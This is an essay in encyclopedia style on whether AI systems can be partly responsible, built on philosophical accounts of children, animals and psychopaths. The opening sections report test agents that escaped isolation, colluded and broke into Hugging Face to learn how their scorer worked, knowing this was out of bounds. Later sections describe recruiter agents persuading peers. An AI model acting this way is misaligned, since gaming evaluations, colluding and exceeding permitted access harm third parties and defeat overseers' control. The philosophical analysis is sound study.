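# Children, Animals and Psychopaths as Models for the Partial Responsibility of AI Systems

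## What does it mean to be only partly responsible?

An agent is partly responsible for its conduct when it meets some of the conditions for moral responsibility but not others. Philosophers have studied the idea mainly through young children, trained animals and psychopaths (people with a marked lack of guilt and of concern for others). They call them marginal agents because each seems responsible in some ways but not in others. More recently, philosophers and lawyers have considered AI systems alongside them, especially AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions with little step-by-step direction. Today's AI agents are usually built on a language model, a program trained on text to produce text.

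In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given its agents hacking problems, some of which had no solution, and meant to keep the agents apart, but some 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began to cooperate on cheating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They write that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gave more weight to the agents' search for solutions online and wrote of "dangerous actions that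 no human directed".

Are the agents in any sense responsible for the break-in? A human burglar who knew he was doing wrong and went ahead to help his friends would have little excuse. It is much harder to settle whether it makes sense to resent the agents as we would resent him, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Causing harm, being responsible, being held responsible

Something can be causally responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. *Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a faulty gasket that makes a car break down. People can also cause harm without being blameworthy, as when a toddler does so, or when an adult flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. The OpenAI agents are clearly responsible in this causal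 sense, since their actions brought about the break-in.

A moral agent is a being with the capacities needed to be responsible for anything at all, whatever it has done so far. Philosophers treat normal adult humans as the standard case and generally hold that very young children and animals lack these capacities. They disagree about what the capacities are, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the main dispute to Immanuel Kant and David Hume. Kantians emphasize the ability to act on reasons, while Humeans emphasize feelings such as sympathy, shame and guilt.

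According to the same entry, moral agency probably comes in degrees, since none of these abilities seems to be all-or-nothing. One way to be partly responsible is to have all the abilities of an adult but less of each, as an older child may. But an agent might also have one ability in full and hardly any of another. It might reason about what to do as well as anyone while feeling nothing for the people its decision affects. Such an agent doesn't fit anywhere on a scale from toddler to adult. The older child may need only time and teaching, but there is no particular reason to think that time would help an agent whose abilities are this uneven.

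Being responsible for a particular act takes more than being a moral agent. The act must also come from the agent's powers in the right way, which is why the woman at the switch is a moral agent and yet not to blame for the explosion. Being held responsible is something that other people do to an agent when they blame, thank or punish it or ask it to make amends. Fischer and Tognazzini (2011), in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility*, draw the line between an agent's connection with her action and her possible dealings with her moral community. The two can part company: a mob may blame an innocent man, and a guilty one may die with his reputation intact. Anger at an AI agent, however widespread, would therefore not be enough to show that the agent is responsible. (The word also names duties, as when parents are responsible for a child's care, but that is a separate subject.)

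### Resentment, excuse and exemption

The English philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through these responses. His paper "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the source of much of the present literature, starts from how much people care about the attitudes that others show them. If someone breaks your wrist out of contempt, you feel a resentment that you would not feel if they had broken it by accident, even though the injury is the same. Similarly, you feel little gratitude to someone who helps you by chance. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, indignation and similar attitudes "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show one another. He thought that a demand for regard lay behind them, meaning a demand that others take our interests and point of view into account when they decide what to do.

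A person who has caused an injury may not be a proper target of resentment, for one of two different reasons that the philosopher Gary Watson later called excuse and exemption. An excuse clears a normal agent of blame for one act. Someone who says "I didn't see you there" is explaining that he did not disregard you, and he remains as open to resentment as anyone else for whatever he does next. An exemption wholly or partly frees an agent from blame because of the kind of agent it is. Strawson's examples include children, people with serious mental illness, people with no moral sense, and some people whose upbringing was especially unfortunate. An exempt agent may have done the harm on purpose, but nobody could reasonably demand better of it.

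People regard exempt agents with what Strawson called the objective attitude. They see the agent as someone or something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". The attitude can include fear, pity or even love, but not resentment. The border between this attitude and the one people take toward responsible adults is not sharp. Strawson remarked that parents treat young children with a shifting mixture of the two. OpenAI's handling of its model after the break-in fits the objective attitude closely. The company quarantined the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), delayed other training runs, tightened its security and sped up the training meant to make its models behave as intended.

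One might instead try to excuse the agents. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's early statement that the models had acted without malicious intent and only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". That would be a weak excuse for a person. Strawson held that people resent indifference as well as contempt and malevolence, and a burglar who bears his victim no grudge has still been indifferent to him. Ignorance would be a better excuse, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. If they knew this in the sense that a person would, the obvious excuses fail, and the remaining question is whether AI agents are exempt because they are not the kind of thing from which anyone can demand regard.

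The agents are not exempt merely because their training made them act as they did. OpenAI did find that a training run which fed into the model had reinforced similar kinds of cheating, and thinks this may have contributed. But Strawson wrote his paper to answer a similar argument about human beings. Some philosophers held that if determinism is true, and earlier causes fix everything a person does, then nobody is a proper object of resentment. Strawson replied that people exempt one another for particular abnormalities, such as delusion or the lack of a moral sense, and that determinism would not show that everyone is abnormal. Critics such as Paul Russell have answered that it might still show that normal people are incapacitated in a way that matters. Still, anyone who thinks that human beings are sometimes responsible, and that their conduct has causes, cannot exempt an AI agent merely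 because its conduct has causes too. Something that its training has left it unable to do might exempt it.

On one reading of Strawson, which Watson set out, the practice of holding people responsible comes first, and there is no independent fact for the practice to get right or wrong. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza objected that a group's practices would then be beyond criticism simply because they were that group's practices. The worry is sharper with machines, because the same software would be responsible in a society that habitually resented it and exempt in one that did not. R. Jay Wallace agrees that the facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but he finds in those practices a commitment to fairness, which people can use to criticize particular instances of blame.

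An account based on emotions can also allow for mistakes by asking whether an emotion is fitting. An emotion fits when its object has the feature that the emotion responds to, as fear fits danger. Fear of a harmless spider is a mistake, however common. Resentment can be mistaken in the same way, and whether it is depends largely on what a resentful person takes to be true. For Peter Graham, it is that the other person has violated a moral requirement of respect. Jada Strabbing thinks that resentment involves two thoughts, that the other person showed too little good will and that he could have shown more. Gideon Rosen includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and concludes that resentment is out of place where the wrongdoer could not recognise and respond to the moral reasons. So an agent that shows ill will and is capable of nothing better is a doubtful target for Strabbing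 or Rosen, but may be a fitting one if resentment involves only the thought of ill will. Suggestions by Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert would allow for two kinds of resentment, a simple kind that such an agent can deserve and a more demanding kind that it cannot.

### Watson's two faces of responsibility

Suppose a man grew up among people who taught him cruelty and beat the kindness out of him. He now hurts others because he likes to, and he approves of this when he reflects on it. His childhood does not make him any less cruel, but many people who learn about it hesitate to resent him as they would someone who had every chance to turn out differently. Philosophers have discussed a real case of this kind, the murderer Robert Alton Harris, and an invented one, Susan Wolf's JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up to share his father's values.

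In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf used cases like that of a man made cruel by a terrible upbringing to argue against what she called Real Self views, on which people are responsible for conduct that flows from their own values. These views explain why a man under hypnosis is not responsible, since his values do not govern what he does, but they imply that the cruel man is responsible because his values do. Wolf thought it would be superficial to blame him on that ground alone, because to really blame someone is to judge him as a person, which goes deeper than tracing an act to its source. On her account, a fully responsible person must also be able to form her values in light of what is true and good, and a terrible upbringing can damage that ability.

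Watson replied in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that Wolf had conflated two kinds of responsibility. The first, attributability, concerns a person's "fundamental evaluative orientation", or what he cares about and where he stands. Calling the man cruel is a judgment of this kind. Watson considers it a serious moral judgment already, and he argues that ethical life would be unrecognisable without such judgments. The second, accountability, concerns the demands people make on one another and their adverse responses when others fail to meet them. Adverse treatment raises a question of fairness that describing a character does not. It may be unfair to hold a man fully to certain standards if his circumstances made it "overwhelmingly difficult to develop a respect" for them. On Watson's test, as Levy states it in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is accountable for an act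 if others can fairly sanction him for it.

The cruel man's cruelty is wholly his own, but his upbringing weakens the claim that other people have on him, so it would be wrong to call him half responsible. Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith would resist this division. They hold that assessing someone's moral responsibility means asking whether the act reflects the person's own judgments and attitudes, and by that measure the cruel man looks as blameworthy as anybody. Others want to divide responsibility further, such as David Shoemaker, who separates attributability, answerability and accountability. The Hugging Face agents' break-in might show something about what they are like even if nobody has a moral claim on them that they could have violated. A plain yes or no about whether they are responsible would hide that possibility.

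That possibility bears on who is to blame when a machine does harm. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm that its makers and operators could not foresee or control well enough to deserve the blame. Nobody is to blame in these cases if the machine cannot be blamed either.

The break-in is a poor example of a responsibility gap, though OpenAI's phrase about actions that no human directed invites that description. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this. Humans can answer for those decisions, whatever one concludes about the agents. Even where a gap is real, wanting to fill it is not evidence that the machine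 is responsible. Merely attributing the conduct to an AI system would not fill the gap either, because the gap concerns who can fairly bear the blame.

### What an argument by analogy must show

Comparing an AI system with a child, an animal or a psychopath to settle its responsibility is an argument by analogy. The argument is roughly that a child has a certain sort of responsibility, an AI system is like a child, and so the AI system has that sort of responsibility too. This works only if the child and the AI system share the feature that explains the child's responsibility. Likeness in general is not enough, because any two things are alike in some respect. A wax apple looks like a real one but doesn't nourish anyone, because an apple's looks have nothing to do with why it nourishes.

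A claim of partial responsibility has two parts, and the test applies to each. The cruel man's acts are attributable to him because they come from his values, but his accountability is in doubt because his upbringing impaired his respect for moral standards. An AI system with no grasp of moral standards and no values of its own shares the feature that explains his partial exemption but not the one that explains why his acts are attributable to him. The comparison would then support exempting the system, but not attributing its conduct to it.

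People may also disagree about which feature explains partial responsibility. A Kantian will say that young children are not fully responsible because their reasoning is immature, and a Humean will say it is because their feelings are. An AI system that reasons well but feels nothing would therefore be unlike a child on the Kantian's account and rather like one on the Humean's.

The conduct of the Hugging Face agents is easily mistaken for human self-sacrifice. Some of them risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Andrew Hall, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes this as "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. A soldier who gives up his life for his comrades earns their gratitude because he cared about them more than about himself. The agents' conduct looks similar, but Wijk and colleagues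 report that agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their allotted effort left, and that one recruiter argued that its target had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chance of a passing score. Others took part in experiments that, if unsuccessful, would almost certainly make them fail their own task. This is closer to a sacrifice, although many of those tasks were impossible to begin with. Agents that gave up a task they could have passed, for a result from which they stood to gain nothing, would be better evidence of regard for peers.

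## What do attributability, answerability and accountability each require?

David Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility grew out of people's mixed feelings about marginal agents. A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease may no longer be able to make good decisions about her future, yet she may still be kind. Her daughter can admire her kindness but see no point in reproaching her for her decisions. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argued that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs all three senses, and he used the psychopath as his test case. In *Responsibility From the Margins* (2015), he developed the theory fully and applied it to people with depression, autism, dementia, intellectual disabilities and terrible upbringings.

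Shoemaker keeps Strawson's idea that resentment, gratitude and similar reactions respond to the quality of another person's will. In *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018), a summary of his book, he finds two faults in how Strawson developed it. Strawson never made clear what he meant by "will", and later philosophers have taken it to mean a person's character, her judgment or her regard for others. Strawson also treated will as a single thing that an agent either has or lacks, but Watson pointed out that people whom Strawson would exempt can still be hostile, indifferent or cruel. Shoemaker accepts all three readings of "will". People respond to character, judgment and regard with different emotions, and an agent may be a fitting target for some but not others.

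He calls the relevant emotions sentiments. A sentiment combines a feeling, an appraisal of its object and a tendency to act. Someone who is afraid, for example, feels dread, sees the thing in front of her as dangerous and is ready to run. A sentiment is fitting only if its appraisal is correct. We can therefore find the capacity that each sense of responsibility requires by asking what someone who feels admiration, regret or anger takes to be true of a person, and what that person would have to be like for it to be true.

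### Attributability: cares and commitments

A person who admires someone feels uplifted and wants to be like her. Disdain is the opposite response. Shoemaker groups esteem and awe with admiration, and contempt and hatred with disdain. He thinks these are all responses to a person's character, which he identifies with her "deep self", the part of her psychology that represents who she really is.

Shoemaker's account of the deep self includes both cares and commitments, whereas earlier accounts recognised only one kind of ingredient. Cares are emotional dispositions. A man who cares about his garden is pleased when it does well and miserable when frost kills the beans. Commitments are stands on what is worthwhile. What people call character traits are usually "care-commitment clusters", groups of cares and commitments that strengthen and temper one another. Honesty, for instance, might combine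 a commitment to telling the truth with a dislike of seeing people misled. The commitment keeps an honest woman truthful when she would rather lie, and her concern for her friends affects how she breaks bad news to them.

Attributability does not require an understanding of morality. A man whose upbringing made him cruel is a fitting target of disdain even if he cannot see what is wrong with cruelty. An agent with no cares or commitments would be exempt, and Talbert (2016), in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*, mentions animals and very young children as possible examples.

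People can act in ways that do not come from their character. Someone who washes her hands for the fortieth time in a day, wishing she could stop, is acting on a compulsion, and her washing shows nothing about what she values. Talbert reports that Shoemaker doesn't extend this to every compulsive disorder. Some people with obsessive moral scruples regard the scruples as their own, and what they do out of scruple can still be attributable to them.

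### Answerability: reasons for and against

Regret is the model for answerability. A person who regrets a decision is pained by it, thinks it was a poor one and is inclined to decide differently in future. Pride in a decision is the corresponding positive emotion. Other people can't regret her decision for her, but they can disapprove of it or be disappointed by it, or approve of it if it was good. Shoemaker holds that all of these responses concern her judgment about the worth of reasons, and that others may ask her to answer for that judgment.

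Being answerable takes more than having a reason for what one does. Suppose a woman sells the house she inherited, and her brother, who lives there, asks her why. "I needed the money" gives her reason for selling. But he is also asking why she sold it instead of keeping it, and so what she made of the fact that it was his home. Shoemaker calls reasons of this second kind "instead of" reasons. If she saw his living there as a reason against selling but thought the money more important, she may have judged badly, and she can regret that judgment. If she is unable to see it as a reason against selling, she never weighed it, so she has no such judgment to regret.

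Philosophers use "normative competence" for the ability to recognise and respond to such reasons. An agent that lacks it is exempt from this kind of responsibility, however efficiently it pursues its goals. The exemption may be partial, since someone might recognise financial reasons against a sale but not moral ones.

### Accountability: anger, gratitude and regard

Someone whose phone dies during an important call may swear and hit it, and she may feel much the same heat when a friend lets her down. But her anger at the phone is about the call, and it is likely to pass once the phone works again. Her anger at the friend could last even if the friend were reliable for the next month, because she wants the friend to see and admit having let her down.

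Shoemaker calls the anger that people direct at agents "agential anger". A person who feels it believes that someone has slighted her or someone else, and she has an urge to confront the offender and demand acknowledgment. He speaks of slights because he thinks this anger can fit objectionable behaviour that isn't strictly wrong. The owner of the phone may shout that it did this on purpose, but if she means it, she is mistaken, because nothing in the phone could slight her. Gratitude similarly responds to good will. A person can be glad to have a reliable phone, but the phone has shown nobody any good will.

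Anger therefore concerns what Shoemaker calls regard, which he explains through empathy. Empathy has a cognitive part, which is seeing what matters to another person from her point of view, so that it begins to look like a reason for oneself. It also has an emotional part, which is feeling what she feels. He compares regard to perception because a person can't produce it just by making the correct judgment. A husband may sincerely believe that his wife's interests count as much as his own and still fail to notice that she is exhausted. When she says "Just try to see it from my point of view", she is asking him to see her situation as she does, not to revise that belief.

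An agent that cannot take up another's point of view in this way is exempt from anger and gratitude. This is because an angry person demands that the offender appreciate what he has done to her, which makes sense only if he can understand and meet that demand. It is less clear whether an agent needs both kinds of empathy, so an agent with only one would be a hard case. Shoemaker's summary makes regard depend on both, but a passage that Talbert quotes from the book joins them with "or".

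Talbert doubts that blaming anger always aims at acknowledgment. People are angry with the dead, and with committed gangsters and torturers from whom they expect no change of heart, and their anger does not seem out of place. Shoemaker could reply that a gangster may have a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead could have acknowledged their wrongs while they were alive. If so, the examples show that anger can be fitting without hope of acknowledgment, but only toward people who were once capable of it. Talbert's more serious challenge is that a simple kind of resentment might fit any intelligent being who treats us with unjustifiable cruelty, even if we could never have reasoned with it.

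### A missed meeting

Suppose your friend Ruth has met you for coffee every Thursday since your divorce and knows you look forward to it. One Thursday a colleague offers her a spare theatre ticket. She goes to the play without ringing you, and you wait in the café for an hour.

If Ruth regularly drops her friends when something more exciting turns up, you might reasonably think less of her for missing your meeting, because the pattern shows what she cares about. You might also disapprove of her decision, because she knew that she had promised to come and that you would be waiting, and she thought a play was worth more. And you might be angry that she either never pictured you sitting there or pictured it and did not mind. All three responses would be different if her train had broken down in a tunnel with no phone signal, since she would then have a complete excuse.

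Ruth may also lack responsibility in only one sense. Imagine that she has been a loyal friend for twenty years and went to the play on a whim. Disdain would be a mistake, because the whim has no connection with anything she cares about or stands for. You could still be angry and tell her that she chose badly. According to Talbert, Shoemaker allows for this because he thinks that a person acting on a whim may show a lack of regard without showing anything about her character. Ruth is not an exempt agent here, because she has a character that this one act failed to express. If an agent had no cares or commitments, none of its acts would express a character.

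In another version Ruth has a mild intellectual disability. She says yes to the colleague because he is standing in front of her and asking, and she cannot weigh her promise to you against the ticket. But she is quick to see when a friend is unhappy and hates to be the cause of it. Shoemaker believes that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are in this position. Criticising Ruth's judgment would be out of place, but you could fittingly be angry and want her to feel what she has done to you, because she can feel that without comparing reasons. You could also admire her for the warmth she shows on other occasions.

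Finally, suppose that Ruth is devoted to you and good at weighing reasons, but cannot pick up what other people feel. She reasons that a chat with no particular purpose can wait a week, while the play cannot. You can ask her to justify that and disagree with her answer, but anger would not fit, because you would be assuming she could have seen the evening from your side. Shoemaker gives roughly this verdict on people with high-functioning autism, some of whom, he says, decide well once they have all the facts but struggle to recognise facts that depend on reading others. The verdict applies only to someone whose empathy is limited in this way, which a diagnosis alone does not establish. If Ruth did not know that the meeting mattered to you, she also has an ordinary excuse. Once you have told her, she can weigh that fact like any other, and if she then misses another Thursday for a play, you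 have more reason to disapprove.

According to Shoemaker, the three senses of responsibility are independent, so an agent can be responsible in any one sense without the others. The table gives his view of what each requires.

| Sense | Quality assessed | Capacity required | Fitting responses | What exempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character | Having cares and commitments that conduct can express | Admiration or disdain; also esteem, contempt | Having no cares or commitments |
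| Answerability | Judgment | Recognising and weighing reasons for and against an act | Pride or regret; from other people, approval or disapproval | Being unable to see or weigh the reasons against |
| Accountability | Regard | Empathy: seeing things from another's point of view and feeling with her | Gratitude or anger | Being unable to take up another's point of view |

### Does anger fit the blameworthy, or make them so?

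Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, argues that Ruth is blameworthy because anger at her fits, whereas most philosophers would say that anger at her fits because she is blameworthy. He thinks blameworthiness consists only in the fittingness of anger, at least where accountability is concerned.

Shoemaker's argument starts from a comparison with humour. People find it funny when a ketchup bottle makes a rude noise, when movers lose a piano on the stairs, and when Jonathan Swift proposes that the Irish poor sell their children as food. Theorists have looked for a property that all funny things share, such as incongruity, but many incongruous things are merely baffling. He concludes that funny things have nothing in common except that amusement is a fitting response to them.

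Shoemaker thinks that blameworthy things are a mixed group. People can seem blameworthy for something bad without meeting the usual conditions of having done it knowingly, voluntarily and under their own control. A roofer who throws slates to the ground without looking, and narrowly misses a passer-by, does not know that he is endangering anyone. A man who laughs whenever a woman in a film is beaten by her husband has not chosen to find it funny. Both seem to deserve anger. The usual conditions also do not explain why people are angrier at a texting driver who happens to hit a dog than at an equally reckless one who does not. Shoemaker adds further conditions, finds exceptions to each, and suggests that only anger unites blameworthy things.

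A defender of the usual theory could reject some of these examples. She might say that the two drivers are equally to blame and that people's greater anger at one of them is a natural mistake. Shoemaker acknowledges that philosophers have made this reply and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

Shoemaker's test for blameworthiness is whether anger fits its target, not whether people get angry. Whether it fits depends on facts about the target. In one of his examples, a man misses a lunch date because he would rather stay at home and watch a rerun on television. Anger at him fits if his will was poor, and whether it was poor depends on his reasons and concerns. Human emotions explain why poor will, rather than some other feature of people, makes anger fit in the first place. Humans are built to respond to poor will with anger.

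On this view, responsibility in new kinds of agent, including AI systems, requires nothing beyond the features that make anger and the other emotions fitting. But which features matter depends on human sensibilities, which developed among human beings. A new agent might combine features that people have never met together, such as an excellent grasp of what others feel and no feeling for them, and people with equally good sensibilities might then respond to it differently from one another. Shoemaker accepts that some disagreements about what deserves anger may have no resolution. Disagreements about a new agent seem especially likely to be among them, since nobody has had much practice in judging it.

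Asking people whom they blame would not show which kind of responsibility they have in mind. David Faraci and Shoemaker asked participants to rate the blameworthiness of JoJo, the dictator's son in Susan Wolf's example, on a scale from one to seven. Participants gave him about five, and gave about six to a similarly cruel man without JoJo's upbringing. The difference was statistically significant but small. Shoemaker concedes that participants may not have been thinking of anger at all. Someone who merely despised JoJo could also have given him a high score. A survey about an AI system would have the same weakness unless it asked about disdain, disapproval and anger separately.

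Shoemaker's 2017 argument covers only anger and accountability. He suspects that other emotions pick out other kinds of responsibility in a similar way, but he leaves open that some merely track facts that would hold without them. Disdain might be one of these, in which case whether an agent has a character could depend only on the agent, even if its accountability depended partly on human emotions.

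### Smith's objection: all responsibility is answerability

The main objection to the whole scheme comes from Angela Smith (2012), whose reply, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, borrows Shoemaker's title. She argues that there is one kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for something if it is connected in the right way with her evaluative judgments, or what she takes to be good reasons, which means that others could in principle ask her to justify it. It makes sense to ask someone to justify her contempt for a colleague or her failure to notice that a friend is upset, but not her height, because the first two usually reflect what she thinks is important, even if she never decided on them.

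Shoemaker had argued that some attitudes reflect on a person even though she could not answer for them. His example was a serial killer's mother who judges her son to be worthless but still cares about him. He thought it would be pointless to ask her to justify her care, but that the care is still deeply hers. Smith replies that the mother probably does have reasons, which lie in her history with her son. A woman who had given him up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel the same. Shoemaker had anticipated this reply and thought that such a history might explain the care without justifying it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the matter by example. Her adoption case does show that a mother's care depends on her history with her child. But a dog's attachment to its owner also depends on their history, and few people would infer that the dog has judged its owner to be worth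 caring about.

Smith's other argument concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2011 Shoemaker suggested that a feature of a person is attributable to her if it helps to explain her motives and attitudes in moral and similar matters. Smith points out that the disorder helps to explain these, yet hardly anyone holds people responsible for having it. She imagines someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, then takes it back on learning that Joe has a severe form of the disorder. Smith infers that people make such judgments of character only about those they think answerable.

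The 2015 theory can also explain this, because it ties attributability to cares and commitments, and Joe's compulsion is neither. The speaker could withdraw "coward" because he has learned that Joe stayed away for a reason unrelated to how much he cares about his friend. Joe's case therefore fits both theories. A better test would be an agent whose conduct expresses what she cares about but who cannot defend it, as seems true of the woman with Alzheimer's disease. People who learn that she can no longer explain her choices do not usually stop calling her kind. Smith, who allows for judgments a person is not fully aware of, could say that the woman's kindness still embodies a judgment about what other people are worth. But the more readily one finds such judgments, the less it means to say that an agent can answer for them.

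Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith by arguing that asking someone for a justification can have a point even when they have none to give. He draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that the question "Why?" can be appropriate even when the answer is that there is no reason. Hubbs describes a man who acts on a racial prejudice that he knows no facts support. The man is the right person to ask for a justification, and his lack of one is what is wrong with his attitude. By contrast, Hubbs says, one can scold a puppy for destroying a couch, but it makes no sense to ask the puppy to justify itself.

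This reply works for the man, who gives and weighs reasons all the time but has none for this attitude. The puppy has no answer because it cannot give or weigh reasons of this kind. Many marginal agents fall between the two. The question makes sense for the man, but that does not settle whether it makes sense for them.

Smith also rejects the line between answerability and accountability, which Shoemaker drew in 2011 with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George buys Martha carnations every anniversary despite her hints that she dislikes them, and she gives up on him in quiet disappointment. In the other, she discovers that he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker said that George was answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith thinks that he is answerable in both and has done something much worse in the second.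 If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, George would not have changed, so her outburst could not give him a new kind of responsibility.

In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Shoemaker wrote that he now found Smith's comments on the carnations more plausible, and that Martha's anger about them seemed fitting. He had to give up the example but could keep the distinction, because the 2015 book bases it on the agent's capacities and no longer on how serious the offence is or how the victim reacts. George is capable of regard for his wife in both stories, so he is accountable in both. Testing the distinction requires agents with different capacities, such as the Ruth who cannot weigh reasons and the Ruth who cannot tell what others feel.

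### What would change for marginal agents

If Smith is right, the verdicts on those two versions of Ruth must change. The Ruth with an intellectual disability is responsible for missing the meeting only if her going to the play reflected some judgment of hers about what mattered. If it did, you could fittingly criticise her and be angry with her, though perhaps mildly; otherwise neither response would be fitting. The Ruth who cannot read other people's feelings is responsible for her decision, and whether you may resent it depends on how bad the decision was, your relationship with her and perhaps your own record as a friend. Smith treats these as questions about how to blame someone, which arise only after we have settled that the person is responsible.

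She can still say that an agent is responsible for some of its attitudes and not for others. She also leaves open what it takes to be answerable, so the ability to answer might come in degrees. But she cannot say that an agent deserves admiration for its character if it is not the kind of thing that could answer for it. If the kindness of the woman with Alzheimer's disease did not rest on judgments that others could in principle ask her to defend, it would only be a pleasant fact about her, like a good singing voice.

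Smith's single test is in one respect easier to pass than Shoemaker's. As Shoemaker explains, Smith, Scanlon and Talbert require only that an agent can judge and act on reasons in general, not that it can recognise moral reasons. Shoemaker requires that the agent have access to the reasons against what it does, so on his view an agent that reasoned well about everything except other people's interests would not be answerable for ignoring them. If it also lacked empathy, he would consider only disdain for its character fitting, not anger. On Smith's view, resentment of the same agent would be fitting.

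## In which senses are psychopaths responsible for what they do?

Psychopaths are the human beings who come closest to reasoning well about everything except other people's interests. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the condition, described an intelligent patient who could talk about love, tragedy and goodness but was never moved by them. Cleckley compared him to someone colour-blind. As Sackris explains in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, a colour-blind person seems to see normally until a task depends on colour. Many philosophers have accepted the comparison and asked whether moral colour-blindness exempts a person from blame, but psychologists have struggled to show that psychopaths are morally colour-blind at all.

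Psychopathy, unlike psychosis, does not involve losing touch with reality. A psychopath who robs someone knows that he is robbing her and that the law forbids it, so he cannot plead delusion or ignorance of the facts. If he is less than fully responsible, it is because of the kind of agent he is.

### What the Psychopathy Checklist measures

Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R), which the psychologist Robert Hare based on Cleckley's descriptions. According to *Flavors of Responsibility* (Meyer, 2016), a trained assessor interviews the person for one to four hours, consults arrest records and relatives, and scores twenty traits as 0, 1 or 2. In North America a diagnosis requires 30 points out of 40, though some European countries accept 26. Eighteen of the traits fall into four groups.

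| Group | Traits | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiose sense of self-worth, pathological lying, manipulativeness | 8 |
| Emotional | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behavioural problems, juvenile delinquency, breach of conditional release, variety of crimes | 10 |
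| Ungrouped | Promiscuity, many short marriages or similar relationships | 4 |

The emotional traits largely describe how a person feels about others. According to Hare's manual, a callous person's appreciation of someone else's pain is "merely abstract and intellectual". One man Hare quotes said he sometimes felt bad about hurting people, but that mostly it was like squashing a bug. The antisocial traits mainly record what a person has done, and past conduct is no reason to exempt him from responsibility. Barbara Wootton argued in 1959 that psychopathy could never excuse wrongdoing, because the diagnosis rested on wrongdoing. Baxter, in *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, replies that Hare's checklist identifies a personality type without relying on criminal history. That goes too far, since three of the antisocial traits concern crime. But the arguments for exempting psychopaths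 rest on the emotional traits, so Wootton's objection does little to weaken them.

The same diagnosis can cover very different people. Someone with the maximum score on everything except the antisocial traits would score exactly 30, while someone with no emotional traits could in principle score 32. Meyer contrasts a controlled but uncaring psychopath with an impulsive one who feels some remorse. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that the four groups of traits had contrasting links to how participants answered dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. A study that looks only at total scores could miss such links. The philosophical dispute is mostly about people with pronounced emotional traits, whatever their total score.

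### Do psychopaths know that hurting people is wrong?

Psychologists have tested Cleckley's idea with the moral/conventional distinction, the difference between acts that are wrong regardless of the rules and acts that are wrong only because of a rule. Children as young as three can draw it. They agree that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but they think hitting someone would still be wrong even with the teacher's permission.

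According to James Blair's theory, psychopaths should find it hard to tell moral rules from conventional ones. When a child hits another child, the victim's distress is unpleasant to see. It works like a punishment, and the child who did the hitting comes to think of it as bad. According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, psychopaths have severe difficulties with this kind of learning. They could still find out that there is a rule against hitting, but it might seem to them no different from the rule against talking in class.

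Blair's 1995 experiment, which philosophers have cited ever since, involved ten men he identified as psychopaths from their files. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the participants as psychiatric patients with the legal classification "Psychopathic Disorder". They scored an average of 31.6 on a version of the psychopathy checklist that left out four items. Six of the ten did not distinguish moral from conventional transgressions as the comparison group did.

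As both Sackris and Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, report, the psychopaths Blair tested tended to treat mere breaches of the rules like moral wrongs, and to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules. Some later accounts give the impression that they did make that error. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, writes that for psychopaths "all transgressions are conventional", which may be what the men thought but is not what they told Blair.

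Blair suspected that the men were trying to seem reformed because they hoped for release. On this explanation, they saw all rules as conventions and exaggerated their respect for them all. Some philosophers have instead proposed that the men saw all rules as moral. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the answers of six men who had a motive to mislead.

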